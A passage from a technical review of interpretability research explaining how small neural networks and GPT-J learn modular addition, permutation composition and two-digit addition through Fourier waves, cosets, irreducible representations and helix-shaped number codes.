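- Each neuron has a single frequency. Its input weight for the number *j* is close to α cos(*wj* + φ) and its output weight is close to β cos(*wj* + ψ), where *w* = 2π*k*/23 for some whole number *k*.
- The output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ.
- Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases are spread evenly around the circle.
- All 11 possible frequencies occur, and the neurons have similar sizes α and β.

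The choice of ReLU mattered little after training. He and colleagues replaced it with other functions without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |*x*|, *x*², *x*⁴ and *e*ˣ, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with *x* and *x*³. The functions that work all have an even part, meaning a part that has the same value at *x* and −*x*. The ReLU has one too, since ReLU(*x*) = ½*x* + ½|*x*|, and the ½*x* terms cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Squaring is therefore a reasonable substitute for the ReLU in analysing the finished network, and it makes the algebra much easier.

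### Adding up the neurons

With squaring, a neuron of size 1 adds the following to the score of a candidate answer *c*:

$$[\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)]^2\cos(wc+2\varphi).$$

The sum in brackets equals 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ). Squaring it and multiplying out gives

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c))+2\cos(wc+2\varphi)+\cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big].$$

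The term cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) is largest at the right answer, whatever the neuron's phase. It depends on the doubled output phase: squaring turns φ into 2φ, and the 2φ in the output weights cancels it. The other two terms in the brackets still depend on φ, so they average to zero over neurons with evenly spread phases. This leaves

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Three neurons with phases 120 degrees apart are enough for exact cancellation, but four neurons 90 degrees apart don't cancel exactly because 4φ is a whole number of turns for all of them.

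The result is the Pizza's score with a squared cosine in place of an absolute value, and it has the same weakness when *a* and *b* lie nearly opposite each other. To see what happens when all the frequencies work together, we can rewrite it as

$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

Over the 11 frequencies, the values of cos(*wn*) add up to 11 if *n* is a multiple of 23 and to −½ otherwise. For 3 + 5, the scores are:

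| Candidate answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 8, the right answer | 5.25 |
| 6, which is 3 + 3 | 2.375 |
| 10, which is 5 + 5 | 2.375 |
| each of the other 20 | −0.5 |

He et al. call this a flawed indicator function. A perfect one would peak only at the right answer and have the same value at all the others, but this one also has false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*. These are half as high as the true peak, measured from the −0.5 level shared by the remaining answers.

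The right answer still scores highest because the two false peaks fall on different numbers. With an even modulus, the false peaks can coincide. On a 12-hour clock, doubling 0 and doubling 6 both give 0, so for 0 + 6 the wrong answer 0 would tie with the right answer 6. When *a* and *b* are equal, all three peaks coincide at the right answer.

The network converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, which widens the gaps between them. The scores in the table give the right answer a probability of about 85%. If training doubles every weight, each score becomes eight times as large, and the probability of a wrong answer drops to about two in ten billion.

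The derivation assumes perfectly balanced phases, frequencies and sizes, but in the trained network they are only approximately balanced. To test how much this balance matters, He and colleagues built networks of 128 squaring neurons from the formulas. The loss averaged 1.64 when all the neurons shared one frequency, 0.029 with four frequencies, and less than 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. When the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving every answer equal probability.

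### Why waves and not some other pattern

He et al. split each neuron's random starting weights into a constant and 11 waves, and showed that early in training each wave evolves almost independently of the others. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis assumes the weights should be split into waves. They derive the waves from the training data instead.

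If *a* is fixed at 3, the addition table shifts every *b* by three places, to *b* + 3. When the weights are small, the training data affect the main part of each weight update only through shifts like this one. Shifting a cosine wave produces a combination of the cosine and sine of the same frequency, so a shift never mixes frequencies. By contrast, shifting a spike at a single number moves it to a different number. The Fourier waves are the eigenvectors that all the shifts share.

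The method also makes predictions for other tasks. For XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, Wang and colleagues calculated which frequency should appear and then observed it in trained networks.

### How one frequency wins

At the start, a neuron contains a little of every frequency. He and colleagues describe each of them by its input size α, its output size β and the mismatch *D* = 2φ − ψ between its phases. With squaring neurons and small weights, these change over time according to

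$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}\approx -p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D.$$

A frequency grows fastest when the mismatch *D* is zero. At 60 degrees it grows half as fast, and beyond 90 degrees it shrinks. Under the third equation, *D* also moves towards zero, and it moves faster as the sizes increase, which is why the trained neurons have doubled phases.

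Growth also speeds up with size, because the rates contain products of α and β. Suppose two quantities each grow at a rate equal to their own square. If one starts at 1 and the other at 0.9, the first reaches 100 after 0.99 units of time, when the second is only at about 8. Ordinary exponential growth would preserve the original ratio. A frequency with a slightly better start therefore comes to dominate its neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, where the "ticket" is the combination of starting size and mismatch. If all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch dominates with high probability.

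This also explains how the neurons come to complement one another without coordination. The lottery runs separately in each neuron, so 512 neurons divided among 11 frequencies give an average of about 46 per frequency, and a frequency is very unlikely to be missing. The random starting phases are already evenly spread, and the alignment favours no direction, so they stay that way. (He and colleagues prove this last point for an infinite number of neurons.) The separate lotteries may also be why McCracken and colleagues' networks without a trainable embedding used nearly every available frequency. In a transformer, all the neurons share the same embedding, so their frequencies aren't determined independently, which may be why Nanda and colleagues' network used only five.

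The proofs are more limited than the experiments, covering only squaring neurons trained on the whole table from very small weights, during the early period when the network still gives every answer nearly the same probability. Some results also require each neuron to start with a single frequency. In practice, squaring neurons train poorly because the few that start well aligned outgrow the rest. ReLU neurons train reliably, but a neuron that starts with frequency 1 picks up small amounts of frequencies 3 and 5. According to a calculation by He and colleagues, the push towards each multiple of the original frequency falls off roughly with the square of the multiple.

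A ReLU neuron can also end up without a dominant frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, considers a network with one neuron and no weight decay. The neuron starts out active only for the pair 0 + 0, and its output weights lower the right answer's score. Training lowers the neuron's input until it is inactive for every pair, after which its weights stop changing. Apart from a constant, the weights form a spike at 0, which contains all frequencies in equal amounts. Random starting weights lead to this kind of outcome with nonzero probability. A squaring neuron can't shut down in this way, so the example doesn't contradict He and colleagues' theorems, but it rules out extending them to every ReLU neuron.

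How the numbers are encoded for the network also affects how it learns. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a network whose neurons square their input, with each number encoded as a shifted copy of one fixed pattern instead of as a separate symbol. When the pattern was made of three cosine waves of different strengths, the network learned the frequencies in separate steps, with a plateau before each.

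### The largest margin

Morwani and colleagues had instead asked which finished network is best. For each pair of numbers, they subtract the highest wrong score from the score of the right answer. The smallest of these gaps across all pairs is the network's margin. Since larger weights produce larger gaps, they compare only networks whose weights have the same total size.

Every network with the largest possible margin provably consists of single-frequency neurons and uses all the frequencies. The proof covers networks whose neurons have separate weights for the two inputs, and the two input phases must add up to the output phase. If both inputs share the same weights, their phases are equal, so the output phase is twice the input phase.

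Training favors one frequency per neuron because this gives a larger average margin for the same sum of squared weights. Averaged over the addition table and over the wrong answers, a neuron's margin is a sum with one term per frequency. Each term multiplies the amplitudes of three waves, two in the input weights and one in the output weights. Suppose a neuron puts everything into one frequency and its term is 1. Splitting the weights equally between two frequencies, with the same sum of squares, divides each amplitude by √2. Each term is then 1/(2√2), so the margin falls to about 0.71.

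The two theories are closely related. He et al. show that while the weights are small, reducing the ordinary training loss is nearly the same as increasing the average margin. The product that makes a single frequency optimal in Morwani et al.'s theory also makes the leading frequency's growth accelerate in the lottery.

The margin theorem does not show whether or how training reaches the best network. It also requires training on the whole addition table, with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons (88 for *p* = 23) that square their inputs. Its measure of the network's total size is unusual because it adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises their squares.

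In experiments modulo 71, networks with squaring neurons trained with the matching penalty came close to the predicted margin, and almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty, around 90% of the power was at one frequency. The leakage that He and colleagues found would account for at least some of the difference. The theorem clearly doesn't apply to transformers, which can add perfectly with a few frequencies.

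### What weight decay does during grokking

To study grokking, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the addition table from training and applied strong weight decay. They divided the run into three stages.

During **memorisation**, the network learned all the training pairs. It began with pairs present in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, which are the same input to a network that adds its inputs. Its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero by step 1,000, and it learned them afterwards. Test accuracy reached about 70%, but only because the network had trained on the reverse of many test pairs. It failed on every pair missing in both orders. By the end of this stage, at about step 2,200, most neurons already had a leading frequency, with noise at other frequencies.

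In the **first generalisation stage**, the weights kept growing. The training loss strengthened the leading frequencies while weight decay pruned the rest, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was too small to have much effect, so weight decay dominated. The weights shrank, and test accuracy slowly approached 100% in a **final cleanup**.

The memorised solution here was already a distorted version of the final waves, whereas the usual account describes two competing circuits. The test loss also fell as the weights grew, while in Nanda and colleagues' transformer it fell as they shrank. The networks and training settings differ too much to tell which pattern is more typical. The account of the stages by He and colleagues is an interpretation of measurements, since their proofs include neither held-out pairs nor weight decay.

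Wang and colleagues do include weight decay in their equations, where it acts as a threshold. A frequency's growth depends on products of its sizes, but weight decay shrinks each size in simple proportion, so decay wins if the frequency starts too small. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay on networks trained with 10% of their labels replaced by random ones:

| Weight decay | Outcome |
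|---|---|
| 0 | memorises everything, including the random labels, and gets no test pairs right |
| 0.0001 | learns the correct rule and also memorises the random labels |
| 0.0005 | learns the correct rule and forgets the random labels |
| 0.001 | fails to learn |

Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew were concentrated on one frequency. Correctly labelled pairs drove almost all of their growth.

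The waves can develop even when the training loss hardly changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks to add modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000. In each run the training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%. The share of the variation in the neurons' activity that depended only on *a* + *b* rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even a network with the largest margin reaches only 0.4, because squaring also produces terms in *a* − *b*, 2*a* and 2*b*. They used updates whose length doesn't shrink with the gradient, so the weights were more likely to keep moving while the loss was flat. Their proofs apply only to specially constructed starting weights.

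### Waves in the training steps

All these theories concern networks with one hidden layer. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) looked for waves in the training of a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. Xu found the few directions in which the attention weights moved most over 20 successive updates, then nudged the weights along each direction, measured how much the residual stream changed for every pair of numbers, and averaged the results over pairs with the same sum.

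For the three leading directions, these averages formed waves whose strongest frequency was 25 or 26. In the clearest case, one frequency held 40% of the power, compared with the 2.1% it would have held if power were spread equally. The movement was spread almost evenly across the attention heads, so looking at one head at a time would have missed the pattern. A few directions clearly separated from the rest in all 12 runs that grokked, but in none of the 12 runs on the same tasks without weight decay.

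This fits the idea that training moves the weights along waves, and that weight decay helps to select them. But Xu measured most of the spectra for a single random seed, after the network had generalised, so these measurements can't show that the waves guided the network to its solution. A sharp peak at frequency 25 during the transition is better evidence. Multiplication produced a clear wave only after Xu reordered the numbers by their exponents. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more wave-like than the minor ones, which is puzzling because subtracting *b* means going around the circle the other way. Xu leaves open whether subtraction needs a different set of waves, and conjectures that training in general favours the natural patterns of its task.

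## Combining permutations and the rival explanations of it

The order in which we apply two rearrangements to a set of objects usually affects the result, unlike the order in which we add two numbers. Two teams analyzed the inner workings of the same kind of network, trained to combine rearrangements, and gave incompatible accounts of how it works. Each team supported its account with several experiments. A third team later found that each account described only part of the mechanism.

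### Six orderings of three objects

A permutation is a rule for rearranging objects. Three objects in a row have six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place. Let *s* swap the first two objects, and let *r* move the last object to the front and shift the others one place to the right. Starting from ABC, doing *s* and then *r* gives BAC and then CBA. Doing *r* first gives CAB and then ACB, so the order matters. By convention, *xy* means doing *y* first and then *x*.

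These six permutations form a group. A group is a set in which any two members combine to give a member of the set, and (*xy*)*z* always equals *x*(*yz*). One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member *x* has an inverse *x*⁻¹ that undoes it. Modular addition is the simplest example.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the two permutations that leave position 3 alone form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. If we do either of those two permutations and then *r*, the object in position 3 moves to position 1. Cosets formed this way sort the six permutations by where the object in position 3 goes. Cosets formed by combining in the opposite order sort them by where the object that ends up in position 3 started.

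A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. Suppose the three positions are the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with position 3 at the top. Every permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle. The matrices for *r* and *s* are

$$\rho(r)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(s)=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

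This representation is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle a list of three numbers do split, because every shuffle leaves the list (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the triangle's 2 × 2 matrices. The group's two other irreducible representations, or irreps, assign a single number to each permutation. One assigns 1 to every permutation. The other, called the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

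### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. The main network had a separate embedding for each input, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and a score for each possible answer.

In their account, the embeddings turn the inputs *x* and *y* into the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*), and the neurons multiply these to get ρ(*xy*). The score of a candidate answer *z* is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

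$$\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z^{-1})=\rho(xyz^{-1}).$$

If *z* is the correct answer, *xyz*⁻¹ is the identity. For the triangle's matrices, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a rotation, so the correct answer gets the highest score. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is twice the score in the Clock algorithm. The account therefore extends the Clock to every finite group.

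Chughtai and colleagues compared the network's scores with the traces for each irrep. Only the sign and the "standard" irrep matched. The standard irrep is a set of 4 × 4 matrices, the five-object counterpart of the triangle's matrices. The two together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings spanned only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for each of the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign.

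Of the 128 neurons, 119 worked with the standard irrep, seven worked with the sign irrep, and two never switched on. The entries of the product matrix ρ(*xy*) explained only 11% of the variance in the 119 neurons, while the entries of the two input matrices explained 77%. Yet removing the product's entries raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 from guessing, and removing the input matrices' entries made no difference.

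This is strong evidence that the scores depend on something closely related to the product matrix. It is less informative about how ReLU neurons could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which Chughtai and colleagues left largely unexplained. Another puzzle is that the 50 networks they trained from different random starting weights learned the standard irrep far more often than another irrep whose matrices are the same size.

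### Tracking cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task, and 100 more on permutations of six objects. They first noticed the same irreps. Then they plotted each neuron's input before the ReLU and saw that it took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

A three-object version of their main example shows how such a neuron works. It checks whether *xy* moves the object in position 3 to position 1. This happens when the position to which *y* sends the third object is the same position from which *x* fills first place. The neuron receives one value from each permutation and adds them:

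| | *y* moves 3 to 1 (−2) | *y* moves 3 to 2 (0) | *y* moves 3 to 3 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* fills place 1 from 1 (2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| *x* fills place 1 from 2 (0) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| *x* fills place 1 from 3 (−2) | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when *xy* moves 3 to 1. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but a second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in those cases. If either neuron is active, *xy* doesn't move 3 to 1, and the output weights lower the scores of all answers that do. Enough neurons of this kind, for different pairs of positions, eliminate every wrong answer.

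Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of the group of permutations of five objects for the one that best fitted each neuron. They measured the remaining variation, which is zero when a neuron's input is constant on every coset. For one neuron, this measure fell from 2.96 at training step 100,000 to less than 0.00001 at step 130,000. Removing the neurons that didn't fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two still reached 98% and 99%.

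They argued that Chughtai and colleagues had mistaken a side effect for the mechanism. Apart from the sign, they found no representation matrices stored in the embeddings and no matrix multiplication in the neurons. The match with the traces could come from counting cosets. For three objects, the trace of ρ(*xyz*⁻¹) is the number of objects that *xyz*⁻¹ leaves in place, minus one. The identity leaves 3 in place, a swap 1 and a rotation 0, so the traces are 2, 0 and −1. The number left in place is also the number of objects that *xy* and *z* send to the same place, so a network that counts these agreements produces scores that look like traces.

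The output weights also supported the coset explanation. Among neurons that tracked the same coset, the output weights had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons that tracked different cosets of closely related subgroups, even though these neurons often shared an irrep. But Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron used a single irrep, when the pattern for most subgroups mixes several.

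They also changed the networks to test their account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53 (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). Because 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so those networks can't be tracking cosets in this way.

| Change | Accuracy, five-object permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
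|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss in both groups. Stander and colleagues had considered this a strange property that only their account explained. Every change had the same kind of effect on both tasks, so these experiments don't favour the coset account. They could have refuted it, but other algorithms would also have produced these results.

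### Vectors that change places

Chughtai and colleagues had published first, without considering cosets. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-object task and examined which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. They found a small set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set, that the irrep's matrices only rearrange among themselves. For the triangle's matrices, the three vectors from the centre to the corners form a ρ-set. In networks trained on permutations of four objects, they recovered the corners of a tetrahedron from the weights. The standard irrep for five objects has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

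Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, *b* and *b′*, and a direction *a* that all the neurons for that irrep share. Its weights for the inputs *x* and *y* and for the candidate *z* are, up to scale,

$$b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a,\qquad -a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b',\qquad -b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'.$$

In the triangle example, each corner has a height along the direction *a*. The first weight is the height of the corner that *x* moves to *b*, and the second is minus the height of the corner that *y* moves *b′* to. The two weights cancel when *xy* moves *b′* to *b*. If the heights of corners 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 0 and −2, the neuron with *b* at corner 1 and *b′* at corner 3 is the coset neuron in the earlier table. The output weight is −1 for candidates that move *b′* to *b* and ½ for the others.

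A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, which makes nine for the triangle. Adding up their contributions gives these scores:

| Candidate answer | Trace | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 2 | 4 |
| The three that differ from it by a swap | 0 | 1, 1 and −2 |
| The two that differ from it by a rotation | −1 | −2 |

The right answer gets a score of 4 for all 36 pairs of inputs. The average scores of the three kinds of candidate are 4, 0 and −2, exactly twice the traces, even though no neuron multiplies matrices. Because this match is in the averages, traces can fit such a network's scores well but not perfectly.

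The formula also explains what both teams observed in individual neurons. The weights are combinations of the entries of one irrep's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They are also constant on cosets, because all the permutations in a coset move *b* or *b′* in the same way. Wu and colleagues proved that a single set of input weights has this form exactly when it has both properties. The earlier accounts did not describe how the neurons fit together.

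The size of the vector sets probably also explains why the networks learned one irrep more often than its rival. The standard irrep's smallest set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. Its rival's smallest set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 of the network's 128 neurons. Ranking all the irreps for five objects from smallest set to largest also orders them from most to least often learned in Chughtai and colleagues' networks.

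### From an explanation to a proof

Wu and colleagues then used their explanation to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. Their program works in three steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong one. In the idealised network this lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so one pair is enough.
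2. For each pair, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones, without calculating all 120 real scores.
3. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation can make it useless. Checking every pair would give the exact accuracy, so the explanation is useful only if it saves time.

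For 45 of the 100 networks, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95%. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. This advantage grows with the size of the group, since making the group ten times as large with the same number of neurons multiplies the time for the proof by about 100 and the time for checking every pair by about 1,000. These times exclude matching each neuron to its vectors, which the researchers did several times for each network, keeping the version that gave the best bound.

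Most of the bounds were close to either 100% or zero. All the networks were highly accurate, so a bound near zero means that the proof failed, and the researchers looked for the reason. In some networks, the direction *a* varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Either fault makes the lead vary between pairs of inputs. At least one of these faults appeared in 45 networks, and the average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

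All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so those properties would not have revealed the gap. Wu and colleagues found it through a failed attempt at a proof. The explanation failed more often for other groups, in 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

A similar program based on the coset account gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. A good bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad one is only weak evidence against it. (Work on networks that find the second-largest number uses a different standard for a full explanation.)

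### Longer sequences

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the task from two group elements to a sequence of *k*. Its theory covers networks with one hidden layer, very small starting weights, and neurons that raise their input to the power *k* or apply a similar polynomial. The network receives each element as a rearranged copy of one fixed pattern.

Such a network learns one irrep at a time, always choosing the highest-ranked one that remains. For irreps with real matrices, the ranking depends on

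$$\frac{S^{\,k+1}}{n^{(k-1)/2}},$$

where *S* is the irrep's strength in the fixed pattern and *n* is the number of rows in its matrices. At equal strength, an irrep of single numbers ranks twice as high as one of 4 × 4 matrices when *k* = 2, and 16 times as high when *k* = 5. Chughtai and colleagues had looked for a strict order from small matrices to large ones and hadn't found it. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the effect is too slight to detect clearly with only two elements.

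Matrix size can't fully explain what the earlier networks learned, though. When each permutation has its own symbol, the formula gives the standard irrep and its rival the same rank because both have 4 × 4 matrices. The number of neurons in a complete circuit does distinguish them, but that count comes from ReLU networks, which this theory doesn't cover.

A single hidden layer also becomes very inefficient as sequences get longer. To add *k* numbers modulo *p*, where *p* is odd, the construction uses (*k* + 1)2^(*k*−1)(*p* − 1)/2 neurons. With *p* = 11, that is 30 neurons for two numbers and 28,160 for ten. The exponential growth is unavoidable in this design because the neurons have to cancel every term that doesn't involve all the inputs.

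Deeper networks can avoid this by combining two elements at a time. A recurrent network can work through the sequence in order without more neurons for longer sequences. A network with many layers can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, so eight elements take three rounds. Marchetti and colleagues constructed the weights for both solutions but didn't prove that training finds them. The recurrent networks they trained learned irreps one at a time and kept them largely separate from one step to the next, which is partial evidence that training can find these solutions.

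### Numbers without inverses

The trace test requires every candidate answer to have an inverse, but some have none under multiplication modulo a number that isn't prime. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so 3 has no inverse and the 15 numbers don't form a group.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that a transformer can still use the test within parts of the table. They sort the numbers by the largest factor each shares with the modulus. Modulo 15, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 share the factor 3, and they form a group under multiplication with 6 as the identity. The inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which equals 6 modulo 15. To score 12 as the answer to 4 × 3, a network could multiply 4 × 3 by 3 and check whether the result is 6. It would first have to determine which group the answer belongs to.

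This works whenever no perfect square larger than 1 divides the modulus. It fails modulo 4, where 2 is the only member of its class but 2 × 2 = 0 is outside that class.

Chen and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 165, where the numbers fall into eight classes. When they ordered the numbers in each class by that class's own group, the embeddings consisted mostly of a few waves. In the largest class, eight of the 79 possible frequencies accounted for 97% of the variation. One head's attention shares changed in blocks that matched the classes, while the other three heads showed finer patterns within each class.

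The traces the account predicts explained between 71% and 99% of the variance in the scores, depending on the class. The highest figure comes from a class of two numbers, where a good fit is easy to get. The lowest, 71.2%, comes from the class of 80 numbers that have ordinary inverses, where the original account should apply unchanged.

Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational and plan to use ablation and patching next. They also leave open how the neurons combine the two inputs, the step that Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained for groups.

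## Two-digit addition in language models

The networks in the last few sections each learned a single operation from examples. A language model instead learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, which only sometimes contains sums, but it can still complete "36+59=" with "95". In most of the models discussed here, that answer is a single token, so the model has to finish the calculation in one pass through its layers, without writing intermediate steps.

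Researchers have described this calculation as rotation around circles, as a large collection of simple rules, and as separate processing of each digit. These accounts overlap more than they first appear to, but they differ on where the model adds the extra ten from 6 + 9.

### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They then focused on GPT-J because its MLPs have the simplest design.

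After GPT-J's first layer, the activations for the numbers 0 to 359 already contained strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. There was also a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay roughly in order, like marks on a ruler. The ruler broke off at 100, so three-digit numbers probably have a different code. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the activation *h*(*a*) for each number *a* with a line and four circles:

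$$h(a)\approx a\,u+\sum_{T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100}\left[\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\Big)v_T+\sin\!\Big(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\Big)w_T\right].$$

Here *u*, *v* and *w* are fixed directions in activation space. With a single circle, the formula describes a helix, since the point goes round the circle as it moves along the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix. They included the period of 100 partly because that wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The wave with period 2 vanished from the transform when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, so they relied on interventions to confirm it.

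In the main test, they patched GPT-J's activation at the first number of a sum such as 36 + 59 into a run on 12 + 59, and measured how much the model's score for the answer 95 rose. They then repeated this with approximations of the activation, including the helix, a polynomial and the first nine principal components. The table gives the average effect of each approximation as a percentage of the full activation's effect, both taken at the layer where they were largest.

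| Task | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| *a* modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix did better than the principal components and came fairly close to the full activation. It still did better when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the rest. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix's directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

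The evidence for the helix is strong for addition and subtraction. But the helix did worse than the principal components at division, multiplication and solving the equation, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must also contain something that these tasks use and the helix leaves out.

### Adding 36 and 59 by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that all three models add with the Clock algorithm, which small transformers use for modular addition. On each circle, the algorithm adds the two numbers' angles to get the angle of their sum.

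| Part of the code | 36 | 59 | Total | Sums that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | numbers near 95 |

No step involves a carry. Starting from 36 and moving 59 steps round the circle of 100 leads to 95, whatever the digits are.

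This scheme also predicts which mistakes are likely. Suppose a candidate answer's score is the equally weighted sum of its cosines on the four circles. The right answer scores 4. An answer that is off by one scores only 1.12, largely because it lands on the opposite side of the period-2 circle. An answer that is off by ten scores 3.81, because it matches perfectly on the three circles with the shortest periods. GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. Its wrong numerical answers were ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the scores of GPT-J's candidate answers usually repeat most strongly with a period of 10. The scores also tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common.

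To test how well a model could add using only positions along a line, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's internal representations of the numbers 0 to 99. The fit was very good (an *R*² of 0.997), but adding positions along the line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right. Small errors in position along the line are enough to turn 95 into 94 or 96, whereas the small circles place those numbers far apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for this reason, though they call their test preliminary.

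### Where the calculation happens

Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for about 84% of the heads' combined effect on the answer. Eleven of them, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes of the two numbers to the last position, where the model produces its answer. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the code of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers.

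Patching experiments support this division of labour. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the outputs matched the helix for *a* + *b* increasingly well and influenced the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the match worsened and more of the influence went directly to the scores. At some layers, replacing the whole activation at the last position with the helix for *a* + *b* worked better than replacing it with 27 principal components.

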